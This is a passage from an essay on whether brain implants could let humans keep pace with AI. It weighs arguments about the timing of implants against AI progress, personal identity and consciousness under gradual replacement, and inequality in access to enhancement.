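*Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* disputes this ordering. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) The post proposes putting electrodes into a brain, connecting them to an artificial neural network and training the network to predict and write the brain's activity. That might allow gradual uploading before anyone has the technology to create AGI. This is a fair reply to Bostrom, because engineers would not need to understand the brain before a network could learn from it. But the post calls the idea "highly speculative" and says that its authors are not neuroscientists. The network would also have to learn from the small fraction of neurons that its electrodes could reach.

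Bostrom's last step is strongest against gradual replacement, because the end product would be a machine mind, and developers could build one without starting from a person. Gradual replacement is also the only form of merging that might produce a mind that runs at machine speed. Bostrom describes a software copy of a brain running ten thousand times faster than the original, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind might keep pace with AI, but AI would probably have reached that speed first. Still, showing that superintelligence doesn't need a human inside it will not satisfy someone who wants to be part of it, because that person cares a good deal about whether the computer is in their skull or in a separate machine.

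### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*. The piece is part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Some writers who doubt that merged humans could keep pace with AI compare them with a horse fitted with the machinery of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. They write that such a horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody would have built it before the racing car, or at about the same time, even by starting work two to twenty years before the first mass-market car. Building a fast machine from scratch is easier than making an animal equally fast, and they expect the same to be true of minds.

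Like Bostrom, they point out that screens already put information from the internet into people's heads. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect in the right way with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing the "data format" the brain stores them in. Keyboards and mice are also hard to beat. Even if someone could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. These figures are only illustrative, and the comparison assumes that AI will scale up without trouble. But the current state of the two technologies supports their view that AI will come first. AI systems already do much skilled work, while no implant has made a healthy person better at thinking.

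Brain research could even widen the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a half-finished account of how the brain stores knowledge would give AI researchers ideas before biologists could complete it.

The horse comparison is less convincing when applied to a faster link between brain and AI. A person who directs an AI through an implant is more like a driver, who travels as fast as the car. The best hope for supporters of merging is therefore that AI will keep needing people to direct it.

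### A fixed gain against a moving target

niplav puts the problem in terms of multiplication. Suppose implants make people twice as effective at supervising an AI. Once the AI becomes twice as capable, the advantage has gone. niplav was writing about supervision, but the same reasoning applies to competition.

It is easy to work out how long such a gain would last. Let k be the factor by which an implant multiplies a person's effectiveness, and let AI's effectiveness double every T months. After t months, AI has improved by a factor of 2^(t/T). The person's gain is used up when that factor reaches k:

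2^(t/T) = k, so t = T × log₂(k)

If an implant multiplies a person's capability by k, AI matches that gain after log₂(k) doublings of its own capability. A twofold gain takes one doubling to match, and a tenfold gain takes about 3.3. The ratio between person and AI is then back to what it was before the implant, regardless of who was ahead at the start.

| Gain from the implant | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every 12 months | AI doubles every 24 months |
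|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 80 months | 159 months |

The four-month column is based on the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. But task length does not measure intelligence, so an AI that can handle a job twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent. Nobody has used the same scale to measure what an implant would do for a healthy person, either. The numbers therefore only illustrate the argument.

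Even a very good implant might do little to help humans keep pace. If the extra computing power of McConaghy's "co-brain" made a person a hundred times more effective, which is a generous assumption, AI would match that gain in a little over two years if it doubled every four months. Neuralink's pivotal trial and the FDA's review alone could take 36 months or more, long enough for something that doubles every four months to grow about 500-fold.

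McConaghy expects implants to perform better with each generation, but merged humans would keep pace only if the implants' benefits doubled at least as fast as AI's capabilities. Suppose an implant starts with a tenfold gain and its benefit doubles every 24 months, while AI's capabilities double every four. The gain would last about 16 months, compared with 13 if the implant never improved. It is hard to imagine hardware in the brain improving on a four-month cycle, because new electrodes usually require surgery, though decoder software can be updated without it. Bostrom gives ease of upgrading as one reason to keep machines outside the body. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has also grown over years rather than months.

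### When the AI half improves

The calculation treats the person and the AI as rivals, but supporters of merging can object that a merged person would have an AI as a partner. The partnership would improve whenever a better model came out, and it could never fall behind AI as long as the human part added something.

One commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group wrote in *SRG 4* that AI on its own would have large deficits in several kinds of thinking, while a human with an AI would be below human level in none. The commenter added that the human would also supply initiative and creativity. This gives the partnership an advantage for as long as AI has such gaps. A comment under *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post, describes "cyborg periods". In each field, people first outperform AI, then people with AI outperform AI alone, and finally AI does better by itself. Merged humans might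 well lead during the middle period, which could begin and end at different times in different fields.

As the AI part improves, the human part takes up a growing share of the time. Imagine a research task that takes a merged person ten hours. The AI part works for nine hours, and the human part spends one hour judging the results and deciding what to do next. If better AI cuts the nine hours almost to nothing, the task still takes an hour. An implant that doubled the speed of the human part would cut this to half an hour. An AI working alone would finish almost at once, so the person would only slow it down unless human judgement made the result better.

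niplav expects this bottleneck to appear once AI passes human ability in most of the skills a task needs. The pair might still do better than the human alone, but it could lose to systems with no human part. The AI's ideas might also grow so unfamiliar that it would have to translate them into human terms, which takes more time. In a 2017 reply to Musk, The Conversation drew a parallel with automation at work, where new machines may create jobs for people at first and later take those jobs over as well. Whether human judgement would go on improving the result is an empirical question, and studies of people working with AI give some evidence on it.

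e184 accepts that human thinking is a bottleneck, but treats this as a reason to go further. It wants implants eventually to improve the brain's internal processing as well as its communication with machines. That would turn a faster link into an added layer and might shorten the human hour in the example. To keep pace, however, the human part would have to go on speeding up as fast as the AI did.

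In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thought the enhancements on offer would not let people keep up with AGI for "more than a few weeks or months". He expected AI research to rapidly improve the machine part while the brain stayed much the same, until the cyborg was basically an AI system. He also thought the main bottleneck was the speed of human thought, whereas Musk thinks it is communication bandwidth. Shulman gives no calculation for his estimate, and people would keep up for longer if AI improved more slowly than he expected.

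But a short lead could still matter, even if enhanced humans could not remain equal to machines. Shulman thought the value of enhancement would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI. If a few months of clearer thinking led people to build a safe system instead of a dangerous one, the effects would last long after the lead was gone.

### If AI slowed down

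Slower progress in AI would prolong the gain from an implant more than most improvements to the implant itself. At the four-month doubling rate, the gain from a tenfold implant would last about nine months longer than the gain from a twofold one. If AI's doubling time rose to 24 months, the gain from the twofold implant would last 20 months longer than it does at the four-month rate, as the table shows. No gain would run out during a complete halt in AI progress.

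*We have to Upgrade* guessed that, counting from 2023, people would lose control of AI in about six years, around 2029, but would need about 15 years, until around 2038, to substantially upgrade their minds. The post attached very large error bars to most of these estimates. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, arguing that even a prototype that reliably made chimpanzees much smarter would probably need that long to get through adaptation, ethical review and human testing. Another, who had left a doctorate in neuroscience to work on AI safety, thought people would need a delay of about 20 years, and that a given amount of effort would do more to lengthen the delay than to speed up enhancement.

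If AI keeps accelerating, brain implants are unlikely to arrive in time or to help for long. This weakens the argument for merging, which usually begins with the claim that nobody can stop or slow AI. A slowdown would give implants a real chance, but it would also mean that people had found another way to keep some control over AI. Merging might still be worthwhile then, but it would no longer be the only option.

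Yudkowsky and Soares support making people smarter, though they don't expect augmented humans to match a superintelligence. They say that augmentation is "no substitute" for halting AI research, but they hope that smarter people could solve the alignment problem during a halt. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they write that the problem looks solvable in principle, but that people are not yet intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be a good sign that it works. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that humans come "pre-aligned" in ways that machines do not, since people share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning.

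*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues more simply for the same view, that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce threats to humanity's existence (X-risk). It argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the best. This is plausible as a general rule, but again much depends on who becomes smarter first.

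This support for smarter humans isn't specific to implants, either. Shulman thought it would be hard to greatly enhance adults with BCIs, because much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development. Genetic engineering could act earlier in life but would take decades to have an effect. He thought BCIs might help slow AI down if they let American and Chinese leaders verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI.

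## The case that the merged mind would not be yours

An implant that let people keep pace with AI would not benefit anyone who did not survive merging with it. Susan Schneider, an American philosopher, argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging carries this risk. Whether a person survived would depend on what a person is and on whether machine parts can be conscious. Philosophers have settled neither question, so people who got the implants might end their own lives while believing they were improving them.

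Schneider imagines a shop in the 2040s called the Center for Mind Design. It sells two chips, Human Calculator for exceptional mathematical ability and Zen Garden for the meditative states of a Zen master. Customers may soon also be able to buy Merge, a series of enhancements that moves all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) assume that the procedures are medically safe and ask whether anyone should buy them.

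Their answer starts from essential properties, the characteristics a thing must keep to continue existing. A person can lose a tooth or a job and still exist, but if an enhancement removed an essential property, the customer would be gone and somebody else would enjoy the new abilities. It is also possible that nobody would enjoy them. People are conscious, meaning that it feels like something to see, hear and think, and nobody knows whether silicon can support consciousness. If it can't, a customer who replaced the brain areas responsible for consciousness would become what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves as before but experiences nothing. Schneider told Horgan in the interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that consciousness might then limit how far people could enhance themselves, while AI would face no such limit.

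In August 2019 Schneider took the argument to a wider audience in the Financial Times, warning of "suicide for the human mind". She used the term "brain drain" for the point at which someone who keeps adding chips dies. She also told The Next Web (*Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself*, 2019) that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact". She worries about replacing too much healthy tissue, but admits that she cannot say how much is too much, since a limit of 15 per cent would be as arbitrary as one of 75 per cent.

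The article borrows an example from the novelist Greg Egan, in which a chip called the jewel sits in a person's head from birth and learns to imitate the brain perfectly. The adult may then have the brain removed. *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's* quotes Schneider, who finds it implausible that consciousness would jump to the jewel when the brain was destroyed. The jewel was never the person, because it had existed alongside the brain for years.

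A buyer can treat the choice as a bet. Let p be the probability that she does not survive, G what she gains if she does, and L what she loses if she doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G / (G + L)

Suppose she has 40 good years ahead and merging would make them a tenth better. She would be risking 40 years to gain the equivalent of four, so she should refuse if she thinks the chance of losing them is above 4/44, or about 9 per cent. Someone with a month to live who might gain 40 years could accept a risk of up to 99.8 per cent. This fits what Schneider told Horgan, that if a brain tumour gave her a month to live, she might opt for some brain chips and hope to be lucky. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar used a similar wager to argue that people with good lives ahead of them should not stake those lives on uploading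 as long as a machine copy might lack consciousness.

However, nobody has a defensible figure for p, and operating on people would not provide one, because whoever woke up would remember being the patient and say the operation had gone well, whether or not the patient had survived.

### What makes someone the same person

Philosophers use "the same person" here to mean the very same individual. Identical twins could be alike in every respect and still be two people, and if one died, the other's survival would not save her. An account of personal identity has to explain what makes someone today the same individual as someone years ago.

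On the brain view, a person lasts as long as their brain stays alive and working, even if its molecules are replaced. Schneider sometimes states this view as the claim that people are the material they consist of, which is too strict. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book, points out that a person who was simply the matter of their six-year-old body would have ceased to exist long ago.

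The main rival account bases identity on psychological continuity, which means overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A woman of 80 who has forgotten her schooldays is still linked to them if she remembers being 50 and, at 50, remembered school. On this account, the brain matters only because it carries the memories and character, and something else might carry them instead.

Kurzweil holds a version of this called the pattern view. He notes that the matter in his brain keeps changing and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. If a person is a pattern of computation, a machine could continue that pattern. Schneider replies with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a dying man, Jake Sullivan, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the tube and still dying, while the android leaves to live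 his life. The two have the same pattern, so the pattern view implies that both are Jake, even though they are two people. Schneider considers adding a rule that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that rule the android is not Jake, but nobody else could survive by uploading either.

Goldwater similarly objects in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were abstract, like the text of a novel, and that there could then be as many instances of a person as copies of a book. These objections apply most strongly to scanning and copying. If chips took over one at a time inside a working brain, there would be no second Jake and no sudden jump to another place.

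The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worried too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of one brain into separate bodies, and each half works well. The original person cannot be identical to both survivors, since they are two people. But it would be odd to call the operation as bad as death when it leaves two survivors. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological relation between earlier and later selves, even when they are not the same person.

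Parfit's view makes merging less frightening, but it may also weaken the reasons for wanting it. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond human limits, rely on two incompatible ideas. They believe people could survive uploading because a person is only a pattern, yet their wish to survive makes sense only if identity is something deeper, as most people assume. This argument seems too strong, because someone who accepts Parfit's view can still want her projects and memories to continue. She just has less reason to insist that whoever continues them be strictly her. For people who deny that there is a self at all, survival is not an issue, though they might still want superintelligent successors for those successors' own sake.

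No account of personal identity has majority support among philosophers. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, though it did not ask about uploading. Of the respondents, 38 per cent considered this survival and 31 per cent death.

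The accounts disagree much less about some forms of merging than about others:

| Account | Faster link | Added layer | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain view | The person survives | The person survives while the brain keeps working | The person dies at some point, with no sharp line |
| Psychological continuity | The person survives | The person survives unless memory or character changes too abruptly | The person survives if each new part preserves enough memory and character |
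| Pattern view | The person survives | The person survives if the pattern may change gradually | The person survives on the same condition, whatever the material |
| Parfit's view | Almost everything that matters remains | What matters remains to the degree that the psychological connections do | The same, whatever the material |

### One brain function a year

A long series of small changes is harder to judge than one large operation. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a memory chip, adds another for internet access years later, and then keeps adding more. She asks at what point they would stop being the same person.

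Imagine that Ruth is 40. Every year a surgeon replaces one of her brain functions with a faster machine version and removes the tissue that used to do the job. In order, the functions are navigation, face recognition, arithmetic, language, working memory, long-term memory, attention, emotion and planning, and in the tenth year the surgeon replaces whatever is left. (Real brain functions share tissue, so no surgeon could separate them this neatly, and a brain might not accept the parts at all.)

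On the brain view, Ruth is in little danger in the first year, because people survive strokes that destroy plenty of tissue. By the end of the tenth year she is dead, since she has no living brain. It is most natural to date her death to the year when her remaining tissue could no longer support thought without the machine, which is around year seven or eight if thought requires attention and emotion. A defender of the brain view cannot name the day, but Ruth still dies, just as a man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes bald without having a first bald day.

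According to the psychological continuity view, Ruth survives an operation if enough of her memories, intentions and concerns carry over. Replacing the tissue she uses for navigation or arithmetic would threaten few of these. The sixth operation is more dangerous because it removes the tissue that holds her memories. If the new chip stored only new memories, Ruth would lose most of her psychological connections to her earlier self and would probably cease to exist. If the surgeon copied her old memories across first, she would survive. She might also wake from the eighth operation with a different character, but her memories and plans would still connect her with the woman who went in. On this view, she can survive the whole series if enough carries over each time, even if at 50 she has little in common with the woman she was at 40.

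On a strict pattern view, Ruth would cease to exist in the first year, because a faster part changes the computation her brain performs. But learning Spanish changes it too, and nobody thinks that ends a person's existence. Kurzweil's stream analogy suggests a looser reading, on which the pattern may shift as long as each version grows out of the last. Ruth would then survive all ten operations, but this reading still needs a rule for how much may change at once. It also faces a problem if the hospital keeps the removed tissue alive and assembles it into a second Ruth, since both women would have a continuous history going back to the 40-year-old.

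On Parfit's view, what matters is how strongly the later Ruth is connected to the earlier one. That connection can weaken gradually, so it is a mistake to look for a fatal year. Suppose each operation preserves a share c of the remaining direct connections, such as memories, intentions and traits, and that nothing lost comes back. After n operations, the share left is cⁿ. After ten annual operations, Ruth keeps 82 per cent if c is 98 per cent, but only 35 per cent if c is 90 per cent. These numbers are invented. People also lose memories and traits over an ordinary decade, so the fair comparison is with a Ruth who never had the operations.

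All this assumes that the chips can support consciousness. If they cannot, Ruth's experience disappears along with the tissue that produced it. She might lose the sight of familiar faces in the second year and the feeling of emotion in the eighth, and by the tenth she would have no experience at all. The machine would still hold her memories, but she would hardly have survived in a sense she cared about.

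### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers argues that consciousness would not disappear in this way as long as each chip responded to its inputs exactly as the tissue did. The patient would then behave as she always had and say she was as conscious as ever. There are three possibilities for her experience.

- It might vanish suddenly when one part goes in. But the surgeon could divide that part into ten smaller ones and fit them in turn, then divide again. Either the change becomes gradual, or a single neuron makes the difference between full consciousness and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
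- It might fade. Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely reporting vivid colours. She would reason as well as ever and yet be completely wrong about her own experience.
- It might stay the same throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible of the three.

Chalmers's argument, usually called "fading qualia" after the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, depends mainly on his claim that the patient's consciousness would not fade. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex are blind and insist that they can see. But they also bump into furniture and invent what is in front of them, whereas Chalmers's patient would show no fault of any kind. That makes it harder to believe, though still possible, that she is wrong about her own experience. Chalmers adds that nobody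 knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and he sees no principled reason why they could do it and silicon couldn't. Those who hold that consciousness is essentially biological reject this starting point. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. He calls today's AI arguably intelligent already, and asks whether it could ever be conscious.

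Chalmers's argument about survival has the same gradual structure. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave is surely still Dave after one month, and no later month seems any different. If each month's Dave is the same person as the last, then the Dave of month 100, who has no biological brain, is still the original person. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that some tiny replacement kills him, or that he survives only to a lesser and lesser degree. Chalmers answers that the brain's ordinary exchange of matter would then be gradually killing everyone. He also argues that if Dave stayed conscious throughout, there would be a single stream of consciousness, which he considers an extremely strong basis for saying that the same person continues.

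Chalmers also takes seriously the case that an uploaded copy would be someone else. If a scanner copied Dave into a computer without harming him, the biological Dave would have the better claim to his house and friends, and it's natural to say that the digital one is somebody else. Destroying the original should not turn the copy into him. Chalmers is unsure which side is right about sudden uploading and would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life.

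Unlike Dave, Ruth buys faster parts, because parts that worked exactly like her own would give her no advantage. Faster parts will change her behaviour, so she and her doctors could no longer point to unchanged behaviour as a reason to assume that her experience had not faded. A cautious surgeon might install an exact duplicate first and speed it up only once it had settled in. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a change to a wholly different cognitive architecture if it came one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But his argument about fading doesn't support that claim, which rests entirely on a psychological view of identity.

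### Schneider's answers

Schneider hopes to settle the question about consciousness by experiment. In her "chip test", surgeons replace a small piece of tissue with a chip in an area responsible for some aspect of consciousness, and researchers watch for losses, including any the patient reports. According to *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, a single failure would reveal little, because another chip might succeed. If chips of every possible material and design failed, that would suggest that AI cannot be conscious.

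A chip that copied the tissue perfectly would lead the patient to report normal experience whether or not she had any. The test can therefore expose a chip that works badly, but a pass is evidence that she has experience only if one already accepts something like Chalmers's argument that such a patient could not be so wrong about her own experience.

Even a trustworthy test would not settle the question of identity. Turner and Schneider see no way to test the competing accounts of identity, because an upload or an exact duplicate would have all the person's memories and would believe that it was her. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and argue that, with so much disagreement, people should be suspicious of any claim that an enhancement extends life, since it might end it instead. They also want brain-enhancement devices regulated as the United States regulates drugs, with sellers required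 to disclose the dispute over identity along with the medical risks. Their model is genetic testing, where many American medical centres require patients to talk to a counsellor before and after the test.

More usefully, they suggest that AI parts should supplement intact brain tissue rather than replace it, which would keep the person alive on the brain view as well. Schneider herself would prefer slow biological enhancements. She and Turner add that a radical enough change might still end the person even if no tissue is removed.

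This advice would allow much of what supporters of merging want, including a faster link and a cautious version of an added layer. Schneider told The Next Web that in the radical merger Musk envisions, the brain would be "diminished or destroyed", but his tertiary layer is supposed to join the two layers the brain already has. Her argument applies better to Kurzweil's long-term hopes and McConaghy's "co-brain", since McConaghy expects the machine eventually to replace the biological brain. It would apply to Musk's plan only if the added layer gradually took over the brain's work and the brain tissue was no longer used.

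### Whether the mind is already partly outside the head

Another reply to Schneider is that she puts the boundary of the person in the wrong place. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that the mind extends beyond the skull. Their best-known example, which *Right to mental integrity and neurotechologies* retells, has two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook he always uses. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's neurons do for her, so it is part of his mind. Their argument relies on the parity principle, under which a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

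Andy Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. He argued that it is basic to human nature to build thinking systems that are part biological and part not. On that view, an implant would continue something people have done since they began to write, and would invade the self no more than Otto's notebook did.

The philosopher Brie Gertler rejects the picture of the self behind this. She argues that the self, strictly speaking, includes only occurrent states, which are the thoughts and feelings a person is having at the time. On her view, Otto's notebook is outside his self, but so are the addresses stored in Inga's brain. If Gertler is right, Ruth's sixth operation would not remove any part of her self, provided the new memories came to mind as the old ones had.

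Turner and Schneider accept part of Clark and Chalmers's case. If psychological continuity is what matters, a memory aid could strengthen it by helping someone with Alzheimer's disease keep memories. They are less sure that such aids would help if identity also depends on being able to tell a connected story of one's life, as narrative views hold. Some people wear a small camera that takes pictures throughout the day, and software edits these into a visual diary. The diary might help its owner tell her story, or she might stop composing the story herself and leave it to the software.

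The extended mind thesis supports adding a layer to the brain better than it supports replacing the brain. It is a theory of where thinking happens, and it does not imply that a person would survive losing the part of the mind inside the head. Otto's notebook might be part of his mind, but he would not live on in it if his brain died.

An AI also differs from a notebook because it would supply reasons and preferences that Otto had never considered, whereas he wrote the notebook's entries himself. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should regard AI as part of the self, and describe users incorporating AI-generated preferences and ways of reasoning into their sense of who they are. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. They also warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand their judgement to the machine without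 reflection. Even if someone remained the same person through these changes, they could have reason to regret them.

### Surviving with different values

Agar's main objection to radical enhancement, by which he means raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible, applies even if the person survives the change. In *Humanity's End* he argued that some experiences and relationships are valuable to people because they are human, and might have no value to the beings those people became. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he compared radical enhancement with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a story in which aliens replace people with contented copies. The victims dread the change beforehand, and their replacements are glad of it afterwards. Agar doesn't think this later gladness gives anyone a reason to go through with the change. He doesn't object to moderate enhancement, which leaves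 people able to care about the things they cared about before.

Ruth's eighth and ninth operations are the most likely to raise this worry. Suppose she comes out of them with her memories intact and a clear interest in her old life, but finds her husband's conversation unbearably slow and no longer sees why she taught children to read. On a psychological view of identity, she has probably survived. She is also pleased with the result, though the Ruth of 40 would have been horrified by it.

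The obvious reply is that people change their values all the time. Many teenagers would be appalled by the adults they become, but people don't conclude from this that growing up is a mistake. So a former self's disapproval can't be enough to condemn a change.

Much depends on how the change comes about. When a teenager gives up an opinion after years of work, friendship and argument, she can usually explain why, and her younger self could follow at least some of the explanation. If Ruth's tastes change because a chip processes emotion differently, she may have no reason to offer except that she now feels this way. Some patients with brain stimulators have reported feeling unlike themselves, though their devices treat illness and add no new abilities.

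Turner and Schneider describe milder losses of the same sort. A chip that brought back far more memories might encourage people to live in the past. Faster thinking might not make people happier, because it might also mean more of the restless mental noise that, if Buddhists are right, causes most suffering. Nobody has built these devices, so both claims are guesses.

Ruth could try to protect herself by agreeing to one operation at a time and stopping if she disliked the result. This would work against a chip that made her miserable, but much less well against one that changed what she wanted, because by the ninth operation the first eight would already have changed the person giving consent. For the Ruth of 40 to have a real say, she would have to set the limits before the first operation, and someone else would have to enforce them even after she stopped agreeing with them.

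## The case that merging would divide people and subject some to others

Ruth could limit her later operations only if somebody else enforced the limits, and that person would have power over her mind. Such objections would remain even if merging worked and people survived it. Supporters hope merging will keep machines from ruling people, but critics reply that it could leave some people ruling others, because a few would get it first and somebody would have to run the devices.

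In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) predicts that elites will merge with AI to survive superintelligence and leave everyone else behind. As evidence, Torres cites the gated communities and private bunkers that rich technologists already have. But people who want to live apart from the public may still want to sell to it. Torres also reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, which suggests that AI companies want as many customers as they can get.

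A more careful version of the argument applies even if no one keeps others out. It assumes that better thinking benefits people partly at others' expense, that early users can turn it into money and influence, and that they then use these to gain further advantages.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for something whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. He illustrated the idea with a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. An implant could be a positional good when people compete. A lawyer whose implant let her spot bad clauses faster than her rivals would win their clients, but if all of them paid for surgery to get the same implant, none would gain clients from the others.

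Thinking is only partly a positional good, one whose value depends on having more of it than others. A better contract helps a client, and a correct diagnosis is worth just as much to a patient when other people are clever too. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher who defends enhancement, bases his main reply on this point. He expects many enhancements to make people more productive, as education and information technology did. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, adds that on this view people without enhancements would benefit too, through lower prices, faster science and help with threats such as pandemics.

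Douglas also doubts that all competitive harm is wrong. He imagines Jane, a student who can't afford the latest textbook but has a drug that sharpens her thinking. If she takes it, her classmates do worse by comparison, but they already had an unfair advantage. In another example, a government offers such a drug, along with adult education, to a minority whom an earlier government had shut out of school. An implant could also narrow a gap if disadvantaged people got it first, but if it were left to the market, the people who could pay would more likely get it first.

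### A head start of five rounds

Suppose two groups start with 100 units of wealth each. An implant lets its users increase their wealth by 10 per cent a round, and they reinvest everything they gain. Without it, wealth stays the same. Group A gets the implant at the start, and Group B gets the same one five rounds later. The example leaves out taxes, trade and anything one group does for the other.

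By the time Group B gets the implant, Group A has 100 × 1.1⁵ = 161 units, a lead of 61 per cent. If A then grows at a rate a and B at a rate b, the ratio between them n rounds later is

A's wealth ÷ B's wealth = 1.61 × ((1 + a) / (1 + b))ⁿ

The table gives the position after 20 rounds, when both groups have had the implant for at least 15.

| Once both groups have the implant | Group A | Group B | A's wealth relative to B's |
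|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow by 10% a round | 673 | 418 | 1.61 times |
| A buys newer versions and grows by 12%, B by 10% | 882 | 418 | 2.11 times |
| B learns from A's mistakes and grows by 12%, A by 10% | 673 | 547 | 1.23 times |
| Both grow by 10% until they reach 200, then stop | 200 | 200 | Equal |

The five-round delay sets the size of the lead when B starts, but whether the lead lasts depends on the growth rates after that. If the rates are equal, the ratio stays the same, although the difference grows from 61 units to 255. The gap narrows only if late users grow faster than early ones for a while, either because they have learned from the early users or because the early users have reached a ceiling.

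Nobody knows which row a real implant would follow. Software updates could reach every user at once, which favours equal growth, but new electrodes would favour people who can afford repeated operations. If AI soon overtook merged people, their advantage at work would stop growing. But by then they might own companies, land and data centres, which would keep earning them money however clever anyone else became.

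In the first row, Group B also ends up more than four times as rich as it began. This gain matters most for buying things like food and medicine. B's wealth relative to A's matters more when the groups bid for the same houses or pay for rival election campaigns.

Buchanan's other reply is that valuable innovations spread. Only a few people once knew how to read or had a mobile phone, and now most do. He doesn't think markets alone will always spread innovations fast enough. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), which he wrote with Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, proposes a global institute to speed this up. In some cases, the institute could license an invention to other producers and compensate the patent holder. But mobile phones spread because factories could make them more and more cheaply, whereas implants also need surgeons. Reading took centuries to spread, largely because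 it depended on governments paying for schools.

Public provision could do the same for implants by shortening B's delay and paying for later upgrades, but it would be much harder to arrange between countries. *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* criticises the whole debate for neglecting developing countries. A rich state that gave implants to all its citizens might close the gap among them while widening the gap between them and people in poorer countries.

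### A right to fair access

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, wants human rights law to cover access to brain technology. *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), which he wrote with Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann, proposes five "neurorights" to protect people against misuse of technology that reads or alters the brain. Four concern mental privacy, personal identity, free will and bias in algorithms. The fifth is a right to fair access to mental augmentation, with its benefits shared justly across the population.

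In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), the German legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued that the proposal treated the brain as more special than it is and risked devaluing existing human rights by adding new ones too freely. Human rights law already protects freedom of thought, and courts could develop that protection to cover new devices.

A right to "fair" access might mean that the state pays for everyone's implant, that it pays only for people who could not otherwise afford one, or that nobody may have one until everybody can. These policies would have very different effects on Groups A and B. Even identical devices might not help people equally. Erler and Müller point out that users differ in "BCI literacy", and that training may not overcome the differences if a device picks up some people's brain activity better than others'.

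The right also assumes that augmentation is good for people, since it would help them get devices that the other neurorights mostly protect them from. If a government gave everyone an implant in the name of fairness, people who didn't want one would find it harder to refuse.

### When refusing costs a job

Douglas describes how one person's free choice to be enhanced can put pressure on others. People without enhancements may need them just to stay as well off as they were, and some critics regard this pressure as a soft form of coercion.

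Suppose 100 equally good lawyers compete for 50 jobs. A job is worth 10 to each of them, and getting an implant means a loss of 3 in money and risk. If nobody has an implant, each lawyer has an even chance of a job, worth 5 on average. If only one lawyer got an implant, she would be sure of a job and gain 7 overall. If all the others had implants, a lawyer would gain 2 on average with one and nothing without one. Each lawyer therefore does better with an implant whatever the rest do. If they all reason this way, they will all get implants even though no one forces them to, and each will gain 2 on average instead of 5.

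Now suppose the implant also gives each user a benefit worth 4 that doesn't depend on beating anyone, such as more interesting work. The lawyers then end up with 6 each, more than they had at the start. So whether the race harms them as a group depends on how much of the benefit is positional. But anyone who refused would still get nothing, so the pressure to get the implant would be just as strong.

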